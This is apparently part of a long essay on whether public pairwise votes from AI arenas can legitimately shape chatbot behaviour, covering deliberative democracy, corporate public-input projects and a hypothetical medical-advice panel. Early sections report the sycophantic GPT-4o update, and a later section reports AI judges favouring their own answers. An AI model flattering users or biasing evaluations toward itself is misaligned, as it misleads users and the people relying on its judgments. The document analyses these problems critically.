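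According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. The company says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI made other changes at the same time, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations. It believes that all these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings were therefore probably only part of the cause of the model's sycophancy.

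OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. It did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it, judging by their thumbs ratings, usage and preferences in side-by-side comparisons. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts. It later said this was "the wrong call". In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

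Arena votes differ from these ratings because a ChatGPT user rates one answer from a model she knows and may rely on for personal advice, while an Arena voter sees two answers to the same prompt from unnamed models. If one answer flatters the voter and the other is frank, the comparison gives her a chance to notice the flattery. Nobody has shown that training on Arena votes would have produced the same model.

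But both signals record how someone feels about an answer soon after reading it and before acting on it. OpenAI also relied partly on side-by-side comparisons when it approved the update, so they are not a dependable safeguard. A developer who both trains and tests a model on people's first reactions is likely to miss anything those reactions get wrong. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when users' ratings are good.

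### How a majority's taste becomes everyone's default

Training on votes can also turn a modest majority preference into nearly uniform output. Suppose that 60% of voters prefer a warm letter and 40% prefer a plain one, and that a model starts out writing each kind half the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.405. Under the training formula, the trained model writes a warm letter 60% of the time if λ is 1, matching the vote, but 98% of the time if λ is 0.1. In the second case, the model almost never writes the kind of letter that 40% of voters prefer, even though a ranking based on the same votes would show a fairly close contest.

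People who never voted also use models trained on votes. Someone whose employer chooses her software may have no say in which model she uses, and she may not know that strangers' votes influenced how it talks to her. She also can't check what the model learned from those votes, because a reward model outputs a score without reasons. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, call such reward models "opaque in their evaluation criteria".

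Even voters may have unequal influence on the training. Ban and colleagues removed non-English prompts, vague prompts, and prompts about obscure names from the set they used to train the image generators, because training on the unfiltered prompts gave worse results. A visitor who writes in Portuguese could therefore have contributed votes to the reward model without the generator ever being trained on a prompt in Portuguese.

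The scope requirement creates a further difficulty, because even a well-informed vote on one pair of answers can mislead a developer who is deciding how a chatbot should generally behave. A person may prefer the more encouraging reply every time she compares two, yet not want an assistant that encourages her in everything, including a bad investment. The problem appears only when the encouragement is constant, which a single battle cannot show her. A developer who wants to know how encouraging a chatbot should be has to ask that question directly, or ask people who have used different versions for a while.

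Training can also affect later votes, even if nobody's taste changes. If rival models all learn to write long, warm answers, a voter who wants a short, dry one can only pick one warm answer over another, and the data will contain one more vote for a warm answer.

Tastes may change too, as Elster's fable of the fox suggests. Developers would then be partly measuring preferences that their own earlier models had created. There is little direct evidence of this for chatbots. Researchers could test for it by showing the same pairs of answers to new users and to long-time users with similar backgrounds, or by randomly assigning people to different chatbots for several months and then comparing their votes.

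### What voters agree to

Arena discloses at least part of what happens to votes. It tells users that it passes some feedback to developers. It has also told them that votes "directly shape the model rankings" and that, after removing personal information, it may share their conversations, including by posting them online, to "advance the development of reliable AI".

The legal documents are vaguer about developers. LMArena's *Privacy Policy* says that the companies supplying the AI models may use the personal information people share to help run the service "and for other purposes". It refers readers to those companies' own terms for details, but a visitor in an anonymous battle doesn't know which companies they are until after voting.

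The conditions can also change. LMArena's *Terms of Use Agreement* allowed the company to change the agreement at any time at its sole discretion. Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) was updated on February 23, 2026, while people were casting the five million votes in the image experiment. People therefore cast those votes under at least two versions of the terms.

Reasonably attentive visitors could work out that their votes may help train AI. Many people would consider that enough for a free service with no names attached to the data, and some vote because they hope to improve the models. But accepting the terms only gives a company permission to use a vote, and does not make the vote an instruction about how AI should behave. Clearer terms would inform voters better, but voters still could not consent on behalf of the people who will use the model.

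### Are the alternatives more representative?

Training needs a target, so a defender of arenas can fairly ask what developers should use instead of votes. For mathematics and some coding tasks, they can reward answers that pass an automatic check, a method Lambert lists among the three main ones in post-training. No such check exists for whether a letter is tactful, so training for that has to rely on someone's judgment.

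Preference data for training has traditionally come from paid annotators. They can spend longer on each answer and follow detailed instructions, but there are usually few of them. Anthropic's HH dataset came from 115 people. Annotators may also be chosen for their views: OpenAI selected those for InstructGPT partly because they agreed with its researchers. Annotators often judge answers to requests they did not make, whereas Arena voters know what they wanted from their own prompts. Far more people can also take part in Arena.

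AI judges are cheaper still, but they aren't members of the public. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than humans choose those same answers. For example, if people chose a model's answer in 40% of comparisons, the same model acting as judge would choose it in 68%. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar bias in medicine. Eight AI models ranked one another's answers along with their own, and all eight favored their own, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did.

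Some of this apparent bias may have causes other than favoritism. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better, although a harmful bias remains when they are wrong. That cannot fully explain the medical result, which compares how different judges ranked the same answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. A model that can't answer a question correctly may judge all answers to it badly, whoever wrote them. Allowing for this substantially reduced the measured self-preference. A judge that misunderstands a question is still a poor substitute for the public, but its mistakes then come more from its inability to answer than from favoritism.

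Companies can also write rules for how a model should behave. Written rules have a clear advantage over votes because people can read them and object. But a company's staff usually choose the rules, and a rule has no effect unless the company also trains and tests for it. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though its published rules already discouraged sycophancy.

Rules can also miss much of what people care about. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev only on the checklist of requested details, it won just 36.6% of comparisons with the original model, because the images lost detail and style. Training on votes alone gave 50.7%, and combining votes with both checklists gave 64.2%. The combined method's win rate rose with the number of votes used to train the reward model, from 53.7% with about 10,000 votes to 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with the full set. These figures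 are the defenders' strongest evidence, since they suggest that votes contain information about people's tastes that the researchers' rules left out.

Rules and votes can also be combined. Kao and colleagues propose learning written rules from people's choices between images, so that outsiders can see which qualities people seem to favor. A member of the public who saw a rule such as "prefer photographic realism" could object to it before anyone trained a model on it.

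The defense shows that discarding the votes would leave developers with less information and even fewer people's views, but not that the votes should settle how a model behaves. In practice, they never do so alone. OpenAI notes that the choice of reward signals and their relative weights shapes a model's behavior. Ban and colleagues gave the votes and each of their two checklists the same weight because this worked well in their tests. That is a sensible engineering choice for images, but for a chatbot that answers questions about abortion or chest pain, equal weighting would determine how far popularity may outweigh accuracy or fairness, which no arena has asked its voters about.

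## What deliberation would add

An arena voter who rejects an answer about abortion doesn't have to say why or hear from anyone who liked it. She may have objected to its politics, while another voter may have chosen it because it was clearer than the alternative. If the two talked, they might discover that they hardly disagree. Democratic theorists have long debated whether a collective choice needs this kind of discussion.

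### Is a fair count enough?

Aggregative democrats think that people already know what they want, so a democratic procedure only has to combine their preferences without favoring anyone. The mathematician Kenneth May gave this view strong support in 1952, when he proved that, for choices between two options, majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. Private voting also has an advantage over discussion, since nobody can pressure an anonymous voter or make her feel stupid.

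May's proof does not cover three or more options, where majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that such cycles and similar paradoxes undermine the idea that a vote expresses the will of the people.

Deliberative democrats, including Habermas and Cohen, think people should test their preferences in discussion before anyone counts them. In the most ambitious version of this view, which Elster described in 1986, debate would replace selfish or irrational wishes with informed ones that take account of other people, and counting would become unnecessary because "a rational discussion would tend to produce unanimous preferences". List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, reply that no sizeable population will ever be unanimous.

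A more modest argument is that discussion brings in facts and interests that a voter would miss on her own. For example, a landlord could tell a voter who is a tenant what it is like to receive a letter that cites an invented law.

Fishkin and Luskin (2005) describe a tension between deliberation and political equality. Referendums and polls have given ordinary citizens more influence over policy, but most citizens know and think little about politics, so decisions now involve less deliberation. An arena is an extreme case because anyone can vote and there is no discussion among voters.

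*Strategies of Public Consultation* (Fishkin, 2006) classifies ways of consulting the public by how organizers select people and what kind of opinion they ask for. An arena collects first reactions from people who select themselves. In a Deliberative Poll, the method Fishkin favors, a random sample of the public takes a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, spends a weekend discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts, and then takes the same survey again.

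### How discussion can break a cycle

Discussion can make a vote more meaningful even if nobody's favorite changes. Suppose a company is deciding what its chatbot should do when someone asks whether abortion is wrong. The chatbot could decline to answer, explain the main positions, or give an opinion. The public consists of three equal groups, which rank these options as follows:

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
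|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Decline, explain, give an opinion | No change |
| Neutral | Explain, give an opinion, decline | No change |
| Blunt | Give an opinion, decline, explain | Give an opinion, explain, decline |

Before the discussion, these rankings form a Condorcet cycle. Declining beats explaining, explaining beats giving an opinion, and giving an opinion beats declining, each by two to one.

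The blunt group wants a straight answer and at first finds explaining the positions more evasive than declining to answer. During the discussion, its members come to see the options as a scale of how far a chatbot should go, from declining to giving an opinion. They still want an opinion, but they now think explaining comes closer to that than declining does. Explaining then beats each of the other options by two to one, although the public is as divided as before about which option is best.

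The new rankings are single-peaked, which means the options can be placed on a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, single-peaked preferences always produce a majority winner, the favorite of the median voter on the line. Voters also gain nothing by lying about their preferences if the median voter's favorite is chosen.

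John Dryzek and Christian List argued in 2003 that deliberation can bring preferences closer to this pattern. List's term for one way this happens is "meta-agreement", in which people agree on what they are disagreeing about. List and colleagues give the example of people who learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind power is clean but expensive, and natural gas is in between. They can then rank the three by how much they are willing to pay for cleaner energy. (Wind power has become much cheaper since then.)

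List and colleagues tested the idea on nine Deliberative Polls covering 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas and the future of the British monarchy. For each issue, they found the line that fitted the most participants' rankings and recorded the share of participants whose rankings fitted it. In the abortion example, that share rises from two-thirds to 100%. In the polls, it rose by 10 percentage points on average, with a rise of 15 points among participants who knew more about the issue at the end and 5 points among those who knew less. Agreement on the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues, so the participants had not simply converged on one view.

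The gains came from the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention. On the three most prominent issues, the share fell slightly, by 0.6 points on average. List and colleagues had expected a small effect there because people have usually discussed such issues already, which should bring their rankings close to a single line. But before the polls, the best line fitted only 75% of participants on these issues. The minimum is 67% with three options and no ties in anyone's ranking, so the share had plenty of room to rise. Abortion is at least as familiar as the monarchy, so a company cannot count on a weekend of discussion to produce the neat result in the table.

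Agreeing to place the options on one line can also hide a real disagreement. Some members of the blunt group may have ranked explaining last because they think surveying views neutrally gives a cruel one respect it does not deserve. That concern is separate from how far a chatbot should go. If discussion leads them to drop it, the cycle disappears because the debate has narrowed.

### What happened when companies asked the public

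In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to propose rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults took part, in a sample that matched the population by age, gender, income and geography. On Polis, an online platform, participants agreed with, disagreed with or passed on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes in all.

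The researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. They scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement, and kept those above about 0.72, which requires roughly 85% agreement in each group if the rates are equal. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about 76% of all participants would support it, but its score would be only 0.38. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring largely addresses that concern, but it also removes the principles that most need a decision, which are those on which the groups disagree.

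Huang and colleagues turned the remaining statements into a "constitution", a list of principles. They used it to train a model with Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model judges answers against such principles. They trained a second model the same way on Anthropic's own principles. The two models did about equally well on tests of math, language and helpfulness, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

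Participants read one another's statements but could not discuss them, so the project was closer to a carefully designed vote than to deliberation. Its model was built for research, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one of the project's principles, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Sibarium (2026) reports in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* that the company announced a new 84-page constitution in January 2026. Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee, says in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that he helped write it.

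Meta's Community Forums come much closer to what deliberative democrats have in mind. Meta works with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and polling firms to recruit representative samples from several countries. Participants study briefing materials, talk in groups of 8 to 10 with an AI moderator, question experts, and complete surveys before and after. The 2023 forum on generative AI had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A 2024 forum had 887 from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

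In the 2023 forum, participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should draw on a person's past conversations, as long as the person knows about it. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the forum with influencing the company's approach to chatbot memory, its notifications to users, and its decision to give AI agents a more neutral default. These are product changes, and Meta does not mention changing how it trains its models. Outsiders cannot tell what Meta would have done without the forum.

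In November 2025, Meta held another forum with companies including Microsoft, PayPal and Cohere. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the 503 participants from the United States and India were wary of letting agents handle risky medical or financial tasks, but less so if the user had to give final approval. As of March 2026, Meta had not reported any product changes resulting from this forum.

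Google DeepMind tested whether an AI system, the Habermas machine, could mediate between people who disagree (Tessler, Bakker et al., *Science*, 2024). Members of small groups in Britain each wrote their opinion on a political question. One AI model drafted statements of common ground, another predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule chose a winner. The members then criticized the winning draft, and the system revised it.

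The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were often less divided afterwards. But group members did not talk to one another, so they saw other people's reasons only through the machine's statements. The experiments were about finding common ground on public policy, and no deployed chatbot was trained to follow the results.

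OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project that changed the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of at least five prompts and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The researchers turned some of these disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI decided internally which to adopt.

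OpenAI (2025) clarified in the October edition of the Model Spec that its models may write political content for a broad audience regardless of the topic, politician or party. It did not adopt two changes that many participants supported, allowing more tailored political content and allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had a good reason to hesitate over tailored political content, because someone ranking a single answer cannot see the danger of mass manipulation. But the company did not ask participants whether its final proposals reflected what they meant. It also acknowledged that participants had not weighed principles against one another and needed more time to deliberate.

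Other projects have influenced AI companies less directly. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025, describes a deliberative process on what "politically unbiased" AI should mean in the United States. The organization also says that evaluations on Weval, its testing platform, influenced how developers tuned models that year, but this is its own account of its impact.

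*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a June survey, concludes that major AI companies have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have "meaningfully adopted" them. That judgment is fair, because Claude 3 is the only deployed model discussed here whose developer reported training it on a principle from the public. The other companies changed written rules or product features, and every company kept the final decision.

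### Objections to panels

A random sample of 1,000 people can measure the opinion of a billion to within about three percentage points, an accuracy that even a huge crowd of self-selected voters can't guarantee. A more serious difficulty than the panel's size is that deliberation changes its members' views. The option that the majority preferred changed on eight of the 13 issues in the Deliberative Polls. People who did not take part may still hold the old view, and they can ask why a panel that no longer agrees with them should decide for them.

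The best reply is to publish the panel's reasons so that other people can judge whether the arguments would have persuaded them too. A panel's decision carries less authority if the public never hears the reasons for it. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* likewise holds that people affected by a policy should have the right to discuss it and understand the reasons for it.

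Organizers can also steer the result. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 statements to start the process, reworded some contributions and removed others. They excluded a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity because their model had no means of doing so. That was reasonable for training, but it removed a contested question the public might have wanted to discuss. The researchers published their data and code, so critics can at least check such decisions.

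Openness helps less when the organizer chooses the subject. Meta decides what its forums discuss, so participants can answer its questions thoughtfully but cannot set the agenda. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. This would remove the companies' conflict of interest, but someone would still have to write the briefing materials, and companies might ignore the assembly's conclusions.

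Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examine the charges that group discussion makes people conform, pushes them toward extremes, or lets some members dominate. Deliberative Polls try to prevent this with random groups, balanced materials and trained moderators. Across the 13 issues, agreement on the best option usually did not increase, which is some reassurance about conformity. It is less reassuring about domination, because confident speakers could change a group's views without making everyone agree.

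Deliberation is also slow and expensive. Meta gives technology, internet access and childcare to participants who need them, and no company could do this for every answer a chatbot writes. Meta says it focused the 2023 forum on basic values so that it could apply the results to many later decisions. Those results may become outdated as the technology changes. *Living constitutions* (2026) suggests a process for continually developing a constitution with public participation, which would address that problem but add to the cost.

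Because even a careful process can reach a bad conclusion, *Position* proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no negotiation could remove. That is a sensible limit on what a panel may decide, but people would still disagree about how to apply it. For example, a panel could agree that a chatbot must be honest but disagree about how bluntly it should tell a frightened patient the odds.

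General principles often do not settle which of two answers is better. The public's constitution in the 2023 project favored both answers that are clear and concise and answers that present all sides. If one answer about abortion is short and clear and another is long and balanced, the two principles favor different answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

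The public's emphasis on objectivity also seems to have made its model more willing to answer some questions and less willing to answer others. The model trained on the public's principles explained at length why the moon landing was real, while the comparison model refused to answer. On questions of political opinion, the public's model declined to answer more often than the comparison model. *C3AI* (2025) describes earlier research in which specific principles guided the details of a model's behavior better than general ones, but a panel could not write a specific principle for every situation.

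### Should panels set principles and voters judge answers?

One response to these problems is to have a panel deliberate about contested principles and have arena voters compare particular answers that follow them. Suppose a panel decides that a chatbot should explain the main positions on abortion without endorsing any of them. The developer could discard answers that break this rule and use votes to find the clearest of the rest. The panel would not have to deliberate about details such as paragraph length, and the voters' majority view on abortion would not determine the chatbot's answers.

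This works well for the letter about the broken boiler. After hearing from tenants and landlords, a panel could decide that a chatbot must never invent a law on a user's behalf. The tenant could then choose between a warm letter and a blunt one, both accurate. OpenAI's project also suggests that a panel's agenda could be fairly short, since participants mostly agreed with the existing rules and disagreed mainly in a few areas.

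Leaving quality to voters and political questions to a panel doesn't work for the tone of political answers. Two answers can describe the same positions on abortion without endorsing any of them, yet differ in which side comes first, whether they say "fetus" or "unborn child", and how sympathetically they describe each side's motives. A voter may find the answer that leans her way clearer and fairer without noticing that it leans. Her vote on quality is then also a vote on the political question that the panel was supposed to settle.

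Even a slight preference of this kind can matter in training. Suppose 60% of voters are on one side, and every voter picks the answer that leans their way 55% of the time. The answer that leans toward the majority then wins 51% of battles (0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45), which looks like a tie. But if a model starts out writing both kinds of answer equally often, the training formula from the previous section makes it write the majority's kind 60% of the time with mild training (λ = 0.1) and 88% of the time with hard training (λ = 0.02), even if every answer follows the panel's rule.

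The difficulty remains even when the rules are more detailed. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec bars the company's models from tailoring political persuasion to a particular person. In one of its examples, a father of two young daughters asks a chatbot to change his mind about a candidate. In the approved answer, the chatbot declines to tailor its arguments but then suggests points that might interest him as a parent of daughters. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as tailoring, and a vote on which answer reads better would not settle it.

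The same problem arises outside politics. Choosing how worried a chatbot should sound about chest pain, or whether it should leave out the Pell Grant to keep an answer short, is a choice about who bears a risk as well as about wording.

A panel therefore needs to judge sample answers as well as general principles. OpenAI's participants ranked examples without having to read the whole Model Spec, and people may find it easier to say what they object to in an answer than to write a rule in advance. Votes could help the organizers choose which examples to discuss. If two answers both follow the panel's rule but people on opposite sides of the abortion debate consistently prefer different ones, the answers' wording probably differs politically. The developer should then send that pair to the panel instead of training on the majority's choice. To find such pairs, an arena would have to record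 its voters' politics, as HUMAINE does.

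## What would make a public pairwise signal legitimate

Companies that build or evaluate AI models have so far done most of the work of running panels and collecting votes, which raises the question of how much would improve if a public body took over. The fullest example is in France, where the government has run an arena called compar:IA since October 2024. Visitors question two unnamed models and vote on the answers.

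### France's public arena

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the government's digital directorate, jointly run the site as a free, non-commercial service. The project began with the problem of how to supply French text for training language models while respecting copyright. It now aims to teach the public about AI models and to collect French prompts and preferences that anyone can use. Such data are scarce. French made up only 0.16% of Llama 2's training text, for example.

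By February 7, 2026, compar:IA had received more than 300,000 visitors, 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, and about 89% of the data were in French. Visitors can judge a whole conversation or react to single messages, so the vote total depends on whether reactions are counted. In June, the French Ministry of Culture's *Jeux de données compar:IA* listed 149,000 published votes and 92,800 reactions. The February figure therefore probably includes both. Including both doesn't explain why compar:IA's home page showed only 226,277 votes in June, but outsiders can at least notice the discrepancy because the records are public.

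The ministry publishes the conversations, votes and reactions under Etalab 2.0, the French government's standard open license. It first removes the roughly 5% of conversations that seem to contain personal data. Others may use answers from proprietary models and some open-weight ones for analysis and evaluation but not for training.

The site also publishes a Bradley–Terry ranking, which covered 112 models in June and was developed with PEReN, a government center of expertise on digital platforms. compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* (2026) states that the ranking is not an official recommendation and reflects users' subjective preferences, not the accuracy of the answers.

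### What public ownership changes

Public ownership helps most with publicity. Arena releases a fraction of its votes, while compar:IA publishes everything that passes its privacy filter. Beta.gouv.fr, the government's digital services program, also publishes compar:IA's code. An outsider can therefore check compar:IA's current ranking against the votes behind it.

It also removes a conflict of interest, because compar:IA doesn't earn money from the companies it ranks. Google, Microsoft and others donated computing credits at first, but the project now pays for the models' answers itself. However, a ministry that wants better AI in French has an interest in how French companies do, which is a good reason to publish the votes. In June, models from the French company Mistral AI held second and third place. There is no evidence of favoritism. Voters didn't know which models they were judging,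 they may have liked how Mistral's models write French, and the margin of error for third place extended 11 places down the list.

On inclusion, compar:IA does no better than Arena. It requires no account and doesn't record age, profession or education, so nobody can weight the votes to match the population. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that visitors tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that outreach through schools reinforces this. PIX, a national platform for digital skills, expected more than 1.5 million students to use compar:IA in 2026, about five times the number of visitors the site had received by February. The votes could come to reflect mainly students' preferences, and nobody could tell from the data.

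Voters also get little help reaching a considered judgment. After voting, they learn the models' names and the estimated energy use of each answer, but not whether the answers were true. Termignon and colleagues warn that people may favor long, confident or emoji-filled answers, that a slow response may count against a model, and that some visitors may not read both answers. They add that comparing two answers can hide missing facts, long-term usefulness and safety problems. Some groups discuss the answers together in workshops called *Les Duels de l'IA*, which is closer to deliberation. However, the site collects no voter information that would let researchers study those groups' votes separately.

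The counting rule is Bradley–Terry again, so it ignores how strongly people feel and whether the same people keep losing, whoever owns the site.

compar:IA discloses more clearly than Arena what votes may be used for. Visitors tick a box to consent to the reuse of their data, and the home page states that their votes can help refine future models. In a 2025 survey of people who had requested the data, 8 of the 25 who replied said they used it mostly to train models. But the votes reveal little about how a chatbot should answer patients, because only 3.2% of the prompts concern health. People are often reluctant to submit sensitive questions that the ministry may publish.

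### An illustrative design for medical caution

The design below is an illustration, and its results are invented. Suppose a developer wants to know how cautious its chatbot should be, by default, with adults in one country who ask about symptoms. One sample question comes from a man with mild chest pain after moving furniture, and the developer is considering three kinds of answer:

- A reassuring answer says that a strained muscle is the likely cause and lists warning signs at the end.
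- A questioning answer first asks about warning signs, such as breathlessness or pain spreading to the arm, and then gives advice.
- A cautious answer tells him to seek emergency care at once.

Doctors first remove medically indefensible answers, because the panel's task is to weigh missed heart attacks against needless fear and expense. The table lists the parts of the design.

| Part | Requirement it serves | Main cost | What it leaves unmet |
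|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 people chosen by lottery | Inclusion | Recruitment and pay | People who decline, and people abroad |
| Votes before and after a factual check | Considered judgment | Doctors' time and a longer session | Panelists are calm, while patients may be frightened |
| A counting rule that protects large minorities | Fair aggregation | It can overrule a majority | Small groups with a lot at stake |
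| Published weights and code | Publicity | Some risk to panelists' privacy | Openness about how the developer trains the model |
| An outside auditor | Accountability | Fees, and access to company secrets | Whether the panel faced the right question |
| A route for appeal | Accountability | Delay, and some groundless complaints | People who don't know a model advised them |
| A stated limit on training | Scope | The developer can reuse less of the data | Enforcement against other companies |

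A randomly selected panel of 2,000 would have a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points (1.96 × 0.5/√2000) if everyone invited took part, but many people will decline. Suppose the organizers invite 40,000 people, half of whom worry a lot about their health. If 6% of the worriers accept and 4% of the others do, the panel will have 1,200 worriers and 800 others. Worriers will then make up 60% of the panel instead of 50%, an error more than four times the 2.2-point margin. Quotas for age and education, like those in sortition-weighted RLHF, would correct this only if age and education happened to correlate with worry. The organizers should also ask about health worries in the invitation and try to learn how people who decline differ from those who accept.

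Each panelist compares all three pairs of answers for eight sample questions, once before the factual check and once after. That makes 48 comparisons per person and 96,000 across the panel, nearly two-thirds of the number of votes compar:IA had published by June. At three minutes per comparison, each person needs about two and a half hours, and the briefing brings the session to about four hours. Paying everyone €20 an hour would cost €160,000, not including recruitment, staff and doctors.

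In the factual check between the two rounds, doctors explain how often symptoms like the man's turn out to be serious, what each kind of answer would miss, and how many healthy people it would send to hospital. Suppose 1,280 panelists (64%) at first prefer the reassuring answer to the questioning one. After the check, 320 of them switch and 80 others switch the other way, so support for the reassuring answer falls to 1,040, or 52%.

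Some of those people might have changed their minds simply because someone asked them again. To measure this, a random 500 panelists could vote a second time before they see the check and a third time afterwards. If their support for the reassuring answer falls by four points on the second vote, the facts probably account for only about eight of the 12 points.

The wording of the check also matters. "One in 100 has a heart problem" and "99 in 100 don't" state the same fact but may affect panelists differently. Doctors who disagree about the right level of caution should write the briefing together, and the organizers could test different wordings on random parts of the panel.

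**The counting rule.** Because each panelist judges every pair, the organizers can see whole rankings, which an ordinary arena cannot collect. Suppose that after the check, the panel divides like this on the chest pain question:

| Share of panel | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | Reassuring | Questioning | Cautious |
| 8% | Questioning | Reassuring | Cautious |
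| 10% | Questioning | Cautious | Reassuring |
| 30% | Cautious | Questioning | Reassuring |

Under majority rule, the reassuring answer beats the questioning one 52% to 48% and the cautious one 60% to 40%. But panelists can also mark an answer as unacceptable, and the organizers announce before the vote that any answer rejected by more than 25% of the panel is eliminated. If 30% reject the reassuring answer, 40% the cautious one and 12% the questioning one, the questioning answer becomes the default, even though only 18% rank it first.

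The 52% could fairly object to being overruled by 30%. One defense is that everyone in that majority ranked the questioning answer second, so they lose less than the 30% would have. A 52% majority is also within the margin of error of an even split. But the rule gives objectors extra power, which they can abuse by rejecting everything except their favorite. If all supporters of the cautious answer did that, no answer would survive, so the organizers would need to announce a fallback in advance, such as choosing the answer with the fewest rejections.

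The 25% limit protects only large groups. Suppose 8% of the panel have no health insurance and would pay for a needless hospital visit themselves. These 160 people cannot block the cautious answer on their own, although it would cost them the most. The organizers could publish this group's results separately and require the developer to respond, but results from so few people have a margin of error of nearly eight points. A user setting would also help, as would a short list of settings that passes the test of local stability.

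Outsiders must be able to check the process, so the organizers publish the code, the votes and each vote's weight. Details such as age, region and illness could identify a panelist, so the organizers publish these only in broad categories and give the full record to an auditor. The auditor checks the lottery, the briefing and the count, then tests whether the trained model follows the result. A public fund or regulator should choose and pay the auditor. If the developer did so, the auditor would have the same conflict of interest that Arena has with its customers.

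Anyone the model affects can appeal, including people who were not on the panel. For example, a patients' group might show that the briefing understated a risk for women. The appeal body then has to reply with reasons by a fixed date, and it can order a new vote if the error could have changed the result. A complaint that only repeats the losing side's view would fail.

The developer may use the result in training only to set the default level of caution for adults' questions about symptoms, in one country, for two years. The developer may not use it to decide whether a dose is safe or how to answer someone in a mental health crisis, and may not add the votes to a general pool of preference data. A reward model trained on that pool might learn that people like being asked questions and apply this to unrelated tasks, such as writing a letter about a boiler.

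Turning the result into a written rule with examples is safer, but the rule may still not match the panel's views. When OpenAI turned participants' rankings into proposed rules, it said the only way to know whether a rule matched their views was to go back and ask them. The panel should therefore vote on the final wording after seeing how a model trained on it answers new questions.

### What no ballot can supply

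Even this design leaves three things up to whoever uses the result. The first is whether they respect its scope. The organizers can print a limit on the ballot, but they need a contract, a regulator or a court to enforce it. Publishing the votes makes enforcement harder, because other companies can then train on them for other purposes. compar:IA restricts training based on which model wrote an answer, regardless of what its voters thought they were deciding. An operator could publish the votes for checking and license them separately for training, as long as someone has the power to pursue violations.

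The second requirement is accountability for the decision itself. French citizens can complain to their government about how it runs compar:IA, but the ministry doesn't train the models that use its data. If a company builds a reckless medical chatbot with that data, neither the ministry nor the voters chose to build it. The company should therefore state in advance whether the panel's result binds it, name the executive responsible, and publicly explain any departure from the result.

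*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sets out levels for how much power a company has handed to a democratic process. At the lower levels, the process informs decisions or specifies the options. At the higher levels, it makes the decisions, determines when to reopen them, and helps govern itself. Votes on compar:IA can inform a developer that chooses to look at them. The medical panel would make one decision, if the developer agreed to be bound, but the developer would still have chosen the subject and the three kinds of answer. That may be enough for setting the default tone of health advice, but it would be a weak basis for claiming that the public governs the model.

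The third condition is the chance to revise the decision. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic legitimacy depends partly on whether people can give input on ongoing decisions and withdraw their consent. A vote in a training set is hard to withdraw because its influence is spread through the model. The developer can still change the rule, retrain the model or restore an older version, but must plan for this. The medical rule's two-year limit forces a review, and new evidence about heart attacks should trigger an earlier one.

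The same paper proposes that members of the public collectively raise problems with an AI system after its release. Suppose several hundred women report that the chatbot treated their symptoms as anxiety. Because these women chose to write in, their reports can't show what share of all users had the problem. But the reports can reveal a fault that none of the eight sample questions exposed, and the developer can then investigate how common it is.

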